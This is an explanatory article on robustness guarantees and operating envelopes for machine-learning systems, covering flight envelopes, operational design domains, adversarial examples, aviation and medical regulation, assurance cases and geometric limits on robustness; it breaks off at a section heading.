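# Robustness guarantees and operating envelopes for machine-learning systems

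## What a robustness guarantee claims and what an operating envelope is

A robustness guarantee for a machine-learning system is a claim, backed by evidence, that the system will keep working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings turn difficult. Its operating envelope is the stated set of conditions under which the claim applies. Machine learning means building software by fitting it to data instead of writing out its rules, and engineers use it to drive cars, read road signs and estimate the weight of helicopters. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised for researchers on a US National Science Foundation safety programme, says that users cannot see into the reasoning of today's complex models and that nobody guarantees their predictions are safe. The situation is better for smaller systems and narrower claims, though how much better depends on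 exactly what is guaranteed.

### From aircraft to learned systems

The word "envelope" comes from aviation. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, heights and loads within which it can fly safely. It is often drawn as a plot of airspeed against load factor, which is lift divided by weight. The load factor is 1 in level flight and 2 in a level turn banked at 60 degrees. *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, a textbook chapter from Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, explains that stalling sets the limit at low speeds, while the strength of the airframe sets the upper and lower limits on load factor. Stall speed rises with the square root of the load factor, so an aircraft that stalls at 100 knots in level flight stalls at about 141 knots in that 60-degree turn. Designers of large airliners usually take load factors of +2.5 and −1 as the limits and must build the structure to hold at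 least 150% of the limit load, which they check by loading a real airframe on a ground rig.

The US rule for these aircraft (Federal Aviation Administration, 2002 edition) requires the strength standard to hold at "each combination of airspeed and load factor" on and within the boundary. A finite number of tests can support this claim about infinitely many combinations because physical laws relate them, so an engineer who has measured the stall speed in level flight can calculate it for a turn. The diagram strictly applies at only one weight, and staying below the recommended manoeuvring speed does not protect an airframe from every gust. Airlines also fly inside narrower limits than the manufacturer's, and *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) reserves the term "operating envelope" for those narrower limits. For learned systems, the term is used more loosely, for whatever conditions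 the makers' claim covers.

Helicopters have no onboard sensor that measures their total weight, so crews rely on a deliberately pessimistic sum of the weights of the parts, fuel and load. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates the weight during takeoff from 14 flight measurements, including speed, altitude and engine power. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Each of its layers multiplies its inputs by some of these parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple step, such as replacing negative values with zero. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit recorded examples.

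The envelope of this network consists of a lower and an upper bound for each measurement, over 25 readings taken half a second apart. Engineers call such a written envelope an operational design domain (ODD). A separate check marks the estimate invalid when an input falls outside the bounds.

This envelope differs from a flight envelope in more than its number of axes. No physical law like the stall equation relates the network's error at one point to its error at the next. Verification tools can sometimes calculate this relationship, but the computation required grows steeply with the size of the network. Testing alone cannot cover the space, because ten values for each of the 14 measurements, at a single moment, already make 100 trillion combinations.

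The specified envelope can also be wrong. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) give the example of a learned component for takeoff. Its specified envelope runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 at takeoff, so the envelope in actual use may reach 0.5. The designers also have too few records of takeoffs below sea level to train on, so the part of the envelope that the network can handle starts at zero feet. A harder case, which they call novelty, is an input that lies inside every listed bound but would have fallen outside the envelope if the designers had listed one more parameter. A monitor that checks only the listed bounds will accept such an input.

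### Rare, accidental and malicious events

A rare event here means an unusual combination of conditions that are individually ordinary. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), says its robotaxis treat an unlit traffic signal as a four-way stop and occasionally request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion until Waymo paused the service. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had also knocked out cellular networks. Dark signals, confirmation requests and poor phone connections are each routine, but that day they occurred together in large numbers across the city.

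Accidental events are sensor faults and corrupted inputs that nobody intended. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, gives an example involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. The system includes a component meant to detect when the cameras' view has degraded. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect glare or airborne matter, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. The agency counted nine incidents, one of them fatal. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the detector might have affected three of the nine. The document records concerns and moves the case to a fuller engineering analysis, but does not find a defect. Accidental events can also be frequent, as a follow-up information request from NHTSA describes glare, fog and airborne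 dust as relatively common in driving.

In a malicious event, someone chooses the input to cause a failure. The standard case is the adversarial example, an input deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to see, so that a network gives a wrong answer. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes projected gradient descent, a widely used method for making such inputs. The attacker calculates how changing each pixel would affect the network's error, shifts the image a little in the direction that increases the error, trims the total change back to the permitted size, and repeats.

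Attacks are harder outside the laboratory, where the attacker has to alter a physical object. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some worked every time against particular functions of particular systems, but overall success was much lower than earlier work on academic models had suggested. This is probably because commercial systems commonly keep recognised signs in memory by location.

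The distinction matters because probability applies to the first two kinds of event but mostly fails for malicious ones. An engineer can estimate how often low sun blinds a camera, but an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. If one image in a billion causes a failure, the attacker can search for that image and use it every day. *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act makes a similar separation. One paragraph calls for high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and another deals with attacks, including adversarial examples and tampering with the training data.

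### The three parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee combines a property, a set of conditions and a strength. The property comes from a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. The conditions are the operating envelope. The strength is how firmly the claim holds across those conditions, and it usually takes one of three forms. Write f for the system and x for an input:

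- A for-all guarantee covers a set S without exception: for every x in S, f(x) meets the specification.
- A probabilistic guarantee covers a stated distribution D, meaning a description of how often each input turns up: if x comes from D, then f(x) meets the specification with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number such as 0.01.
- A threat-model guarantee covers an attacker: for every change a that the threat model permits, f(a(x)) meets the specification. The threat model is the stated limit on what the attacker can change, knows and can spend.

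If the threat model limits only what the attacker can change, the threat-model guarantee is a for-all guarantee over the inputs the attacker could produce. Limiting the attacker's knowledge or money as well makes the guarantee weaker, because a damaging input may exist that the attacker lacks the means to find.

The helicopter network must meet two requirements of different strengths. The first is that its average error on test data must stay below 3% of the maximum takeoff weight. Valot and colleagues require enough test data for a 99% probability that the true average lies within a twentieth of the measured one. With that confidence, the true average is below 3.15%, though the error on a single takeoff could be much larger. The 99% is the confidence that the test sample is representative, whereas 1 − δ is the share of inputs that the system handles correctly. The second requirement is a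 for-all claim about stability. Anywhere in the envelope, raising every reading by the smallest step that the computer can represent must change the output by less than a thousandth of its range. A network that gave the same weight for every helicopter would meet this requirement, so the choice of property matters as much as the strength of the claim.

For images, a robustness guarantee usually covers every picture within a set distance, called the perturbation radius, of a correctly labelled picture. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, lists the three common measures of distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel, ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. These measures can rank the same changes very differently. In a 28 by 28 greyscale image with brightness from 0 to 1, changing every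 pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, an ℓ2 distance of 2.8 and an ℓ1 distance of 78.4. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 on all three measures. A guarantee at ℓ∞ radius 0.1 therefore covers the first change but not the second.

A classifier gives each possible label a score and picks the highest. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label, and the robustness claim holds if the margin is positive everywhere within the radius. An attack searches within the radius for a picture with a negative margin. Finding one refutes the claim, but failing to find one may only mean that the search was poor. A verifier calculates a lower bound on the margin across the whole radius. A bound above zero is a certificate, while a bound below zero may mean that the network is vulnerable or only that the calculation was loose. Published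 attack results have tended to overstate how robust defences are. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) therefore set up a public leaderboard with a fixed set of strong attacks and fixed threat models, so that every classifier faces at least the same minimum test.

### One classifier under three claims

Suppose a post office uses a network to read handwritten digits from 28-by-28-pixel images, and the network's makers consider three claims. The faint-change claim, which is universal, is that the network correctly labels every image within ℓ∞ distance 0.1 of any of 1,000 listed clean images. The accuracy claim, which is probabilistic, is that the network correctly reads at least 99% of the images from the office's scanner. The patch claim is that an attacker who can repaint any one square of 5 by 5 pixels cannot turn a correct reading into a wrong one.

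The claim about faint changes can be true even if the network fails on other kinds of change. If the scanner's images are much brighter than the 1,000 clean ones, they lie outside the radius and the network may misread many of them. The proof also does not cover a repainted patch that turns black pixels white, because that change has an ℓ∞ distance of 1.

The accuracy claim can also hold on its own. A scanner almost never produces an adversarial image by chance, so a network can score 99% on ordinary mail and still fail on nearly every image that an attacker has adjusted, as most unprotected classifiers do.

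The patch claim could also be the only true one. A network that classifies several separate regions of the image and combines the results by vote may withstand any change to one small square. But a faint change spread across all the regions, or a blurred scan, could still cause an error.

Experiments show the same kind of gap, at least between certificates and performance on altered images. *CTBENCH* (2024) tested digit classifiers trained for ℓ∞ certificates on images with 15 kinds of corruption. This training helped against most of them compared with ordinary training, but not against a change in brightness. The problem was more serious with small colour photographs. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) reports that classifiers certified by a method based on random noise performed drastically worse under low-frequency corruptions, which alter an image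 smoothly across wide areas. The certificates were still correct, but the corrupted images were a distribution shift, meaning that the data in use differed from the data behind the claim.

### Opacity and change

In ordinary software, an engineer can usually trace a requirement to the code. If a program must brake when the gap ahead falls below ten metres, a reviewer can find the line that sets that threshold. In a learned system, the behaviour comes from data "rather than being specified and programmed", as Kaakai and colleagues put it. When Valot and colleagues wrote their requirements, they could not state the correct weight for a given set of readings, because no formula for it exists, so they specified an average error.

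They could still check the code in the traditional way, by requiring the version on the aircraft to give the same output, bit for bit, as the trained version. That shows that the aircraft runs the intended network, but evidence that it estimates weight well has to come from the network's behaviour.

Their design stores the network's parameters in a data file separate from the program, so the team can retrain the network without changing the code. Evidence about the code remains valid after retraining, but proofs and test scores for the old parameters do not carry over, because the new parameters define a different function. Article 15 nevertheless requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. For systems that keep learning in use, it also requires developers to address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

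When the surroundings change, a for-all proof about an unchanged network stays true, but fewer of the inputs that arrive may fall inside the set it covers. A probabilistic guarantee no longer applies, because the distribution D no longer describes what the system receives. *Science of Safe AI* calls such methods brittle for this reason and points out that in medicine every new patient may be unlike the training data. The system's own scale can also change. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they worked in smaller outages, but by December 2025 the fleet had grown too large for them.

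### Which evidence supports which guarantee

| Kind of evidence | Form of guarantee it can support | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | Any of the three, for idealised systems; it can also show that some guarantees are impossible | Real systems may break the assumptions |
| Proofs about a trained network | For-all; threat-model if the permitted changes form a precise set | Cost on large networks; properties with no formula |
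| Certificates from added random noise | Threat-model, with a small stated chance of error | Covers only the chosen distance and radius |
| Runtime monitors with a safe fallback | For-all, about the whole system | The monitor must recognise trouble without knowing the right answer |
| Statistical bounds from tests | Probabilistic | Test data must match use; very rare events go unseen |
| Simulation and targeted search | Probabilistic, if scenarios come from a stated distribution; otherwise only counterexamples | Realism of the simulator |
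| Attack experiments | None; they can refute a threat-model guarantee | Covers only the attacks tried |
| Tests on corrupted or unfamiliar inputs | Probabilistic, for the tested mix of inputs only | Real shifts may differ from the tested ones |
| Records of deployed systems | Probabilistic, for past conditions | Software, fleet and surroundings keep changing |

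## How standards, regulators and developers specify operating limits

Every form of guarantee depends on someone specifying the conditions it covers. For the helicopter weight estimator, a lower and an upper bound on each of 14 measurements were enough. No such table can list all the conditions a car meets on a public road, and a chatbot receives free text, which has no speed or altitude to bound. Engineers in these fields specify envelopes in quite different ways.

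### Road vehicles: conditions and scenarios

The term operational design domain (ODD) comes from automated driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines it in J3016, which also sets out the six levels of driving automation. Under this definition, an ODD is the set of conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function", including limits on weather, geography, time of day, roads and traffic.

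The higher levels differ mainly in what happens at the edge of the ODD. A Level 3 system drives by itself inside its ODD and prompts a human to take over before leaving it. A Level 4 system must bring the car to a safe stop if nobody takes over. Level 5 has no ODD restrictions, but it still has an operating envelope, because J3016 does not require it to handle conditions that a competent human driver could not manage either, such as a flooded road.

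J3016 leaves the choice of conditions to the manufacturer. ISO 34503 (2023), from the International Organization for Standardization, provides a vocabulary for describing them. It sorts them into scenery (road types, junctions, tunnels), environmental conditions (weather, light, connectivity) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own motion). An ODD written this way might include motorways, exclude snow, and lower the permitted speed when rainfall exceeds a stated hourly rate. The writer also has to decide whether conditions that aren't listed fall inside or outside the ODD.

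Conditional entries like the one on rain are the hardest to specify. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) distinguishes an ODD's taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, from its ontology, which describes how the parameters affect one another. For instance, a car's minimum turning radius depends on its speed. The ranges can be quite obvious, but the relationships are often almost impossible to define beforehand, especially when they involve weather.

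ISO 34503 also separates the operational design domain (ODD) from the target operational domain, which is the conditions the vehicle will actually meet where its operator deploys it. The two differ, for example, when the heavy cargo aircraft take off faster than the specified Mach 0.4.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers harm that occurs without any component failing. For example, a camera facing low sun may work as designed and still miss a pedestrian. The standard calls circumstances such as low sun triggering conditions, and it classifies driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers can address a known hazardous scenario by improving the design or by narrowing the ODD, for example by excluding night driving. They have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios through long road trials, randomised simulation and reports from vehicles in service.

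Nobody can measure the size of the unknown part directly, so the standard has developers set a validation target in advance, such as a number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. They then use the trial results to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The strength of that argument depends on whether the trials resembled later use.

### Aircraft components: ranges and data

Christensen and colleagues describe a driving scenario as a series of snapshots over time, each with a value for every parameter. This suits cars because the danger often lies in how a situation develops, as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a bus. Many learned aircraft components have the narrower job of taking in measurements and returning a number, so Kaakai and colleagues build the ODD around the data a component will receive. Their parameters cover the environment (temperature, wind, dust),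 the aircraft's operation (altitude, speed, pitch) and the health of the system, such as whether it must keep working after a sensor fails.

They then classify data points by where they fall. An edge case has one parameter at its limit, and a corner case has several. An outlier lies outside the region. An inlier is a wrong value that falls inside the region because of a data-handling mistake. If someone enters an airport's altitude of 2,000 metres as 2,000 feet, the value is still well within the takeoff component's range, so a range check won't catch the error.

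The classification also depends on which part of the system the engineer is considering. Takeoff at Mach 0.4 from 1,300 feet below sea level is a legitimate corner case for the whole component but an outlier for the network inside it, which covers only altitudes from sea level up. Another part of the component therefore has to handle that takeoff.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses similar layers in its 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers systems that assist or work with a human. EASA calls for an operational domain (OD) for the whole system and a more detailed ODD for each "AI/ML constituent", meaning one or more learned models with the hardware and software around them. Aircraft makers have long recorded operating conditions, but EASA considers this practice too informal and coarse for learned components, because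 the ODD now determines which data developers must collect.

Around the ODD, EASA builds a process called learning assurance. Conventional assurance starts from requirements and follows them down into the design. Learning assurance adds checks on the data, the training and the trained model, to give confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Several of its objectives bear directly on the envelope:

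- DM-08 asks the developer to confirm that the ODD and the data sets were appropriate. This includes reassessing the ODD itself and checking that the test data cover all of it "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".
- LM-16 asks for confirmation that testing of the trained model is complete. Performance tests need "a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters", while tests of stability, which check the effect of small disturbances such as sensor noise, have to cover the whole ODD.
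- LM-13 adds tests in adverse conditions, on inputs from outside the ODD and on adversarial inputs.
- RU-01 requires anyone reusing a trained model to check that its old ODD is compatible with the new one.

EASA will not for now accept systems that go on learning in operation.

These objectives are guidance, and binding rules are still being developed. EASA has proposed detailed specifications in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which responds to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that public comments had closed in March, that the agency had not yet responded to them, and that a second proposal would apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward),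 symbolic AI and operations where no human user is present.

The aviation industry is writing its own process standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Kaakai and colleagues describe their data-based approach as one of the standard's cornerstones. The standards bodies developing it, SAE International and Europe's EUROCAE (2025), were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE lists further reports for June 2027, including an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

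*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets high-level objectives but gives limited guidance on how to derive an ODD for the learned component from assumptions about the whole system's operation, and then how to apply it to the networks inside that component. Most developers still rely on experts to write the ODD by hand.

### Deriving an ODD from data

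Christensen and colleagues propose to compute the ODD from recorded operations instead. Their method starts with data points that somebody has already judged to belong inside. A simple approach would be to draw the tightest convex shape around those points, but such a shape can enclose regions where nobody has any data. The method instead places a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x) on each recorded point xᵢ. The function equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The total score of a new condition x combines all N functions:

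α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A condition counts as inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold ζ. Developers use held-out data to set ζ so that it wrongly excludes only a small, stated share of genuine operating conditions. If they also have examples known to lie outside the ODD, each must score below a stricter limit. If one doesn't, the method narrows the function that contributes most to its score and repeats the test.

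For example, suppose air temperature is the only parameter, flights were recorded at 10 °C and 20 °C, and each flight has a bell-shaped function with a standard width of 2.5 °C. At 12.5 °C, the nearer function gives 0.61 and the farther one 0.01, for a combined value of 0.61. At 15 °C, each gives 0.135, for a combined value of 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the ODD includes 12.5 °C but excludes 15 °C, even though 15 °C lies between the two recorded temperatures.

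The same data always produce the same ODD, whatever their order, which helps a regulator reproduce the result. But this kind of ODD describes only where the records are, and the network may still perform badly in a well-recorded region. The novelty problem also remains, because people choose which parameters to record. If volcanic ash is not among them, a flight through ash looks like any other flight.

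### How much of the envelope tests can cover

Once an ODD exists, developers have to show that their test data cover it. EASA suggests dividing it into small boxes, called hypercubes, and counting the data points in each. Ten parameters with ten bins each would give 10¹⁰ boxes, and testing each box once at one test per second would take 317 years.

The wording of LM-16 on pairs suggests a target that takes far fewer tests to meet. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and each pair has 10 × 10 combinations of bins, so there are only 4,500 combinations to cover. Each test sets a value for every parameter, so it covers 45 of these combinations, one for each pair.

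The tester needs at least 100 tests, because each pair of parameters has 100 combinations of values, and 121 tests are enough. The tester numbers the parameters i = 0 to 9 and runs one test for every choice of a and b from 0 to 10. In each test, parameter i takes the remainder when a × i + b is divided by 11. Because 11 is prime, exactly one choice of a and b gives any two parameters a particular pair of values, so the tests cover every pair. The remainder 10 has no bin, so the tester can replace it with any value from 0 to 9.

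Those 121 tests cover at most 121 of the ten billion boxes and miss most combinations of three values. Ten parameters form 120 triples with 1,000 combinations each, or 120,000 in total, and the tests cover at most 14,520 of them, about 12%. A car might cope with any two of low sun, a wet road and worn lane markings, but fail when all three occur together. The San Francisco power cut was a combination of this sort. Pairwise tests can also miss failures that depend on the order of events, on differences within a bin or on a parameter that nobody listed.

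The argument for testing pairs comes from conventional software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, found that most of the failures they examined depended on only one or two parameters, and none on more than six. This makes sense because a faulty line of conventional code usually checks one or two conditions. A neural network typically mixes many inputs at every step, so there is less reason to expect the same pattern.

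*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reads EASA's guidance more strictly, calling for at least one test in every box unless the developers can show that the box is impossible or harmless. Its method merges related parameters, identifies which ones depend on each other, uses those dependencies to discard boxes, and then counts what the tests have covered.

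They tried it on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system under development that advises pilots to climb or descend. Five variables describe an encounter: the altitude difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until their closest approach and the system's previous advice. Dividing these variables into the chosen bins gives 55,296,000 boxes. They reduced this to 192,000 by fixing the other aircraft in level flight and ignoring the previous advice.

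The team then removed encounters that could not physically lead to a near miss, which means a vertical gap of 100 feet or less. Their own aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, so with τ seconds left, only altitude differences up to 100 + 53.3τ feet can lead to a near miss. At ten seconds the limit is 633 feet, so another aircraft 1,000 feet above poses no immediate danger. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 boxes.

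Their existing simulation data had 1.97 million rows, but these fell into only 2,001 of the remaining boxes, or 2.62%. So a large data set can leave most of an envelope empty. The method also lists the empty boxes, which the developers can use to design new simulations.

The reductions carry risks. Fixing the other aircraft in level flight excludes from the count every encounter in which both aircraft manoeuvre. Aircraft that are moving apart stay safe only if the system does not wrongly advise a pilot to reverse. Stefani and colleagues stress that one data point is enough to mark a box as covered, even if the system gave the wrong advice there. The approach works best for quantities such as altitude. For camera images, EASA says that nobody can codify all the possible backgrounds.

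### Legal limits on robustness and later changes

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it sets no coverage figure or maximum error rate. Providers must state the system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The article mentions backup systems and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and it directs the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. Article 13 comes closer to requiring an operating envelope, because the instructions must describe the system's intended purpose and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy or robustness.

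These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. THEMIS 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for new rules under the Act, but these do not include the robustness duties. Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft, so EASA is writing its own specifications.

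Regulators must also decide how to handle models that are retrained after approval. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A December 2022 law lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker may then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission.

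Under the FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, a predetermined change control plan should have three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker plans. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release the model, including the results the retrained model must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. Every change must keep the device within its intended use.

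The plan for an alarm that detects when intensive-care patients are deteriorating might permit retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the alarm still catches at least 95% of real emergencies on a fresh test set. A retrained version that caught only 93% could not go into use. If another version could predict emergencies 15 minutes ahead, the maker could not advertise this without a new submission, because the plan did not cover prediction.

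An ODD limits a system's inputs, while a change control plan limits future versions of the model. The plan depends heavily on its test data, because passing gradually means less if the makers keep retraining a model until it passes the same test. EASA warns in its guidance that retraining after a test may make a new, independent test set necessary. The AI Act has a provision similar to a change control plan for systems that keep learning. Changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not trigger a new assessment.

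### Limits for general-purpose models

A general-purpose language model accepts any text. Dividing that text by measurable properties such as length and language would give little information about where the model works, because two messages that match in both can have nothing else in common. Developers therefore mostly limit what people may use the model for, which tools it can operate and which outputs can take effect.

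Suppose, for example, that a health authority lets an AI issue new prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only for acne and only from a short list of topical treatments. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, they review the AI's decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

The short list limits the harm from a bad decision without anyone having to predict what patients will write. If ordinary software checks each prescription against the list, the limit holds even when the model behaves unexpectedly. But a listed drug can still be wrong for the patient, who may have a different skin condition that resembles acne, or may be pregnant and need to avoid some acne creams. The physicians' review is meant to catch those errors, but it becomes lighter after fairly little evidence. If the AI made a serious error in one of every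 hundred patients, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no such errors in the first hundred.

A developer can also limit what a model can do by running it on computers with no internet connection and giving it only the tools its task requires. These limits apply whatever text the model receives, as long as the restrictions are not bypassed.

Rules about permitted use are weaker if nothing outside the model enforces them. A developer can forbid using a chatbot for medical diagnosis, but a user can still describe a rash and ask what it is. The model then has to recognise the request and refuse, so the limit depends on the same opaque behaviour it was meant to restrict.

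A developer can also widen the envelope in stages, as in the acne example, by letting its own staff use a new model before the public can. If no simple count of patients can justify the next stage, the developer can write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the model is safe enough for that stage.

### How an assurance case combines evidence

Fields such as nuclear power, railways and military aviation have long used safety cases, also called assurance cases. A safety case starts with a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. The team preparing the case breaks this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, and explains at each step why the smaller claims together establish the larger one.

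A case for the helicopter weight estimator might begin with the claim that crews can rely on its estimates within the stated envelope. Six smaller claims could support it:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The 28 bounds match the way operators actually fly | Flight records |
| The test data fill the envelope | A count of covered boxes |
| The average error is below 3% | Test results |
| Tiny changes in the readings barely affect the estimate | A mathematical proof |
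| The aircraft runs the same network that the team tested | A bit-for-bit comparison |
| The system rejects readings outside the bounds | Tests with deliberate faults |

Laying out the argument this way makes its gaps easier to find. None of the six claims limits the error on a single takeoff, so the team would have to find evidence about the largest errors or weaken the top-level claim.

If the team has 95% confidence in each of the six claims, its confidence that all six are true could be as low as 70%, because the six 5% doubts could add up to 30%. This calculation also assumes that the six claims are sufficient, which is a matter of judgement because no test result can establish it.

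Critics object that an assurance case can become a way to justify a decision already made. The best-known example is the safety case that contractors completed in 2005 for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed serious dangers. The people who worked on it had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

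Nancy Leveson, a system-safety researcher at MIT, made the objection more generally in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. This bias is probably stronger at an AI company, which both writes the safety case and stands to profit from the release.

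Supporters of assurance cases can reply that the Nimrod's dangers would have existed without any safety case, and that Haddon-Cave was able to identify the faulty reasoning partly because someone had written it down. That is fair, but his review came three years after the crash. A written argument helps before an accident only if an independent reviewer examines it and has the authority to stop the project. Setting the pass mark before the results come in, as the FDA's change control plans do, also helps because developers then have less room to adjust the standard to their existing model.

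## Mathematical limits on what can be guaranteed

An assurance case cannot support some claims because nobody can produce the evidence for them. Since 2018, theorists have proved several negative results about robustness. Each rests on assumptions about the data, the network or the available computing power, so it may not apply to a real system that does not meet them.

### Distance to the nearest error

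The geometric argument is that when inputs consist of many numbers and a classifier has even a small error rate, most inputs must be close to one that it misclassifies. Each number is one dimension, so a 28 by 28 greyscale image has 784 dimensions.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, and each input has 10,000 numbers drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A typical input then has length √10,000 = 100. The errors are as far as possible from the other inputs when they all lie at one end, where the first number exceeds 2.33. Even then, half of all inputs have a first number above 0 and so lie within 2.33 of an error, which is about 2% of a typical input's length. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from 1975, shows that no other arrangement of the errors can increase this distance. Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million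 only raises it to 4.75.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved a similar bound for points on a sphere, where errors are farthest from other points on average when they form a cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, they trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3. It made no mistakes on 20 million random test points. An attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

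The bound applies only to classifiers that make some errors, but a program that compares an input's length with 1.15 makes none on this task, and it withstands any change smaller than 0.15. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network that learned a perfect solution from unlimited data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that gets close to a perfect solution with a modest amount of data.

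For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, assume that no class is too concentrated. Let U be the highest density of a class, where a class spread evenly over all possible images has U = 1. If the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of all possible images, then a random image from the class is either mislabelled or within ℓ2 distance ε of an image with another label, with probability at least

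1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this is over 99.9%. The usual reply is that natural images are far from evenly spread. If the images in a class have 784 pixels and each pixel uses only half of its range, U is 2⁷⁸⁴. The formula then gives no information until ε reaches about 9.3, which is more than the typical distance of 5.7 between two images in the class.

Shafahi and colleagues showed that higher dimension alone does not make classifiers easier to fool. If every pixel of a digit image becomes a 2 by 2 block of identical pixels, the dimension quadruples, while the distance between any two images and the change needed to fool the best possible classifier both double. Their definition of an adversarial example includes altered images that really do belong to the new class. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) separates results that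 use this broad definition from those that require the classifier to be wrong.

Some measurements put real classifiers far from the geometric limit, and others put them close to it. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of images at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary trained network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so geometry would allow a much more robust network. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) added Gaussian noise to photographs, which makes the Gaussian bound apply exactly to the noisy copies. For the five models they tested, the nearest errors were already about as far away as the models' error rates on noisy images allowed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning,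 concludes that the geometric bound probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### What robustness costs in accuracy, data and size

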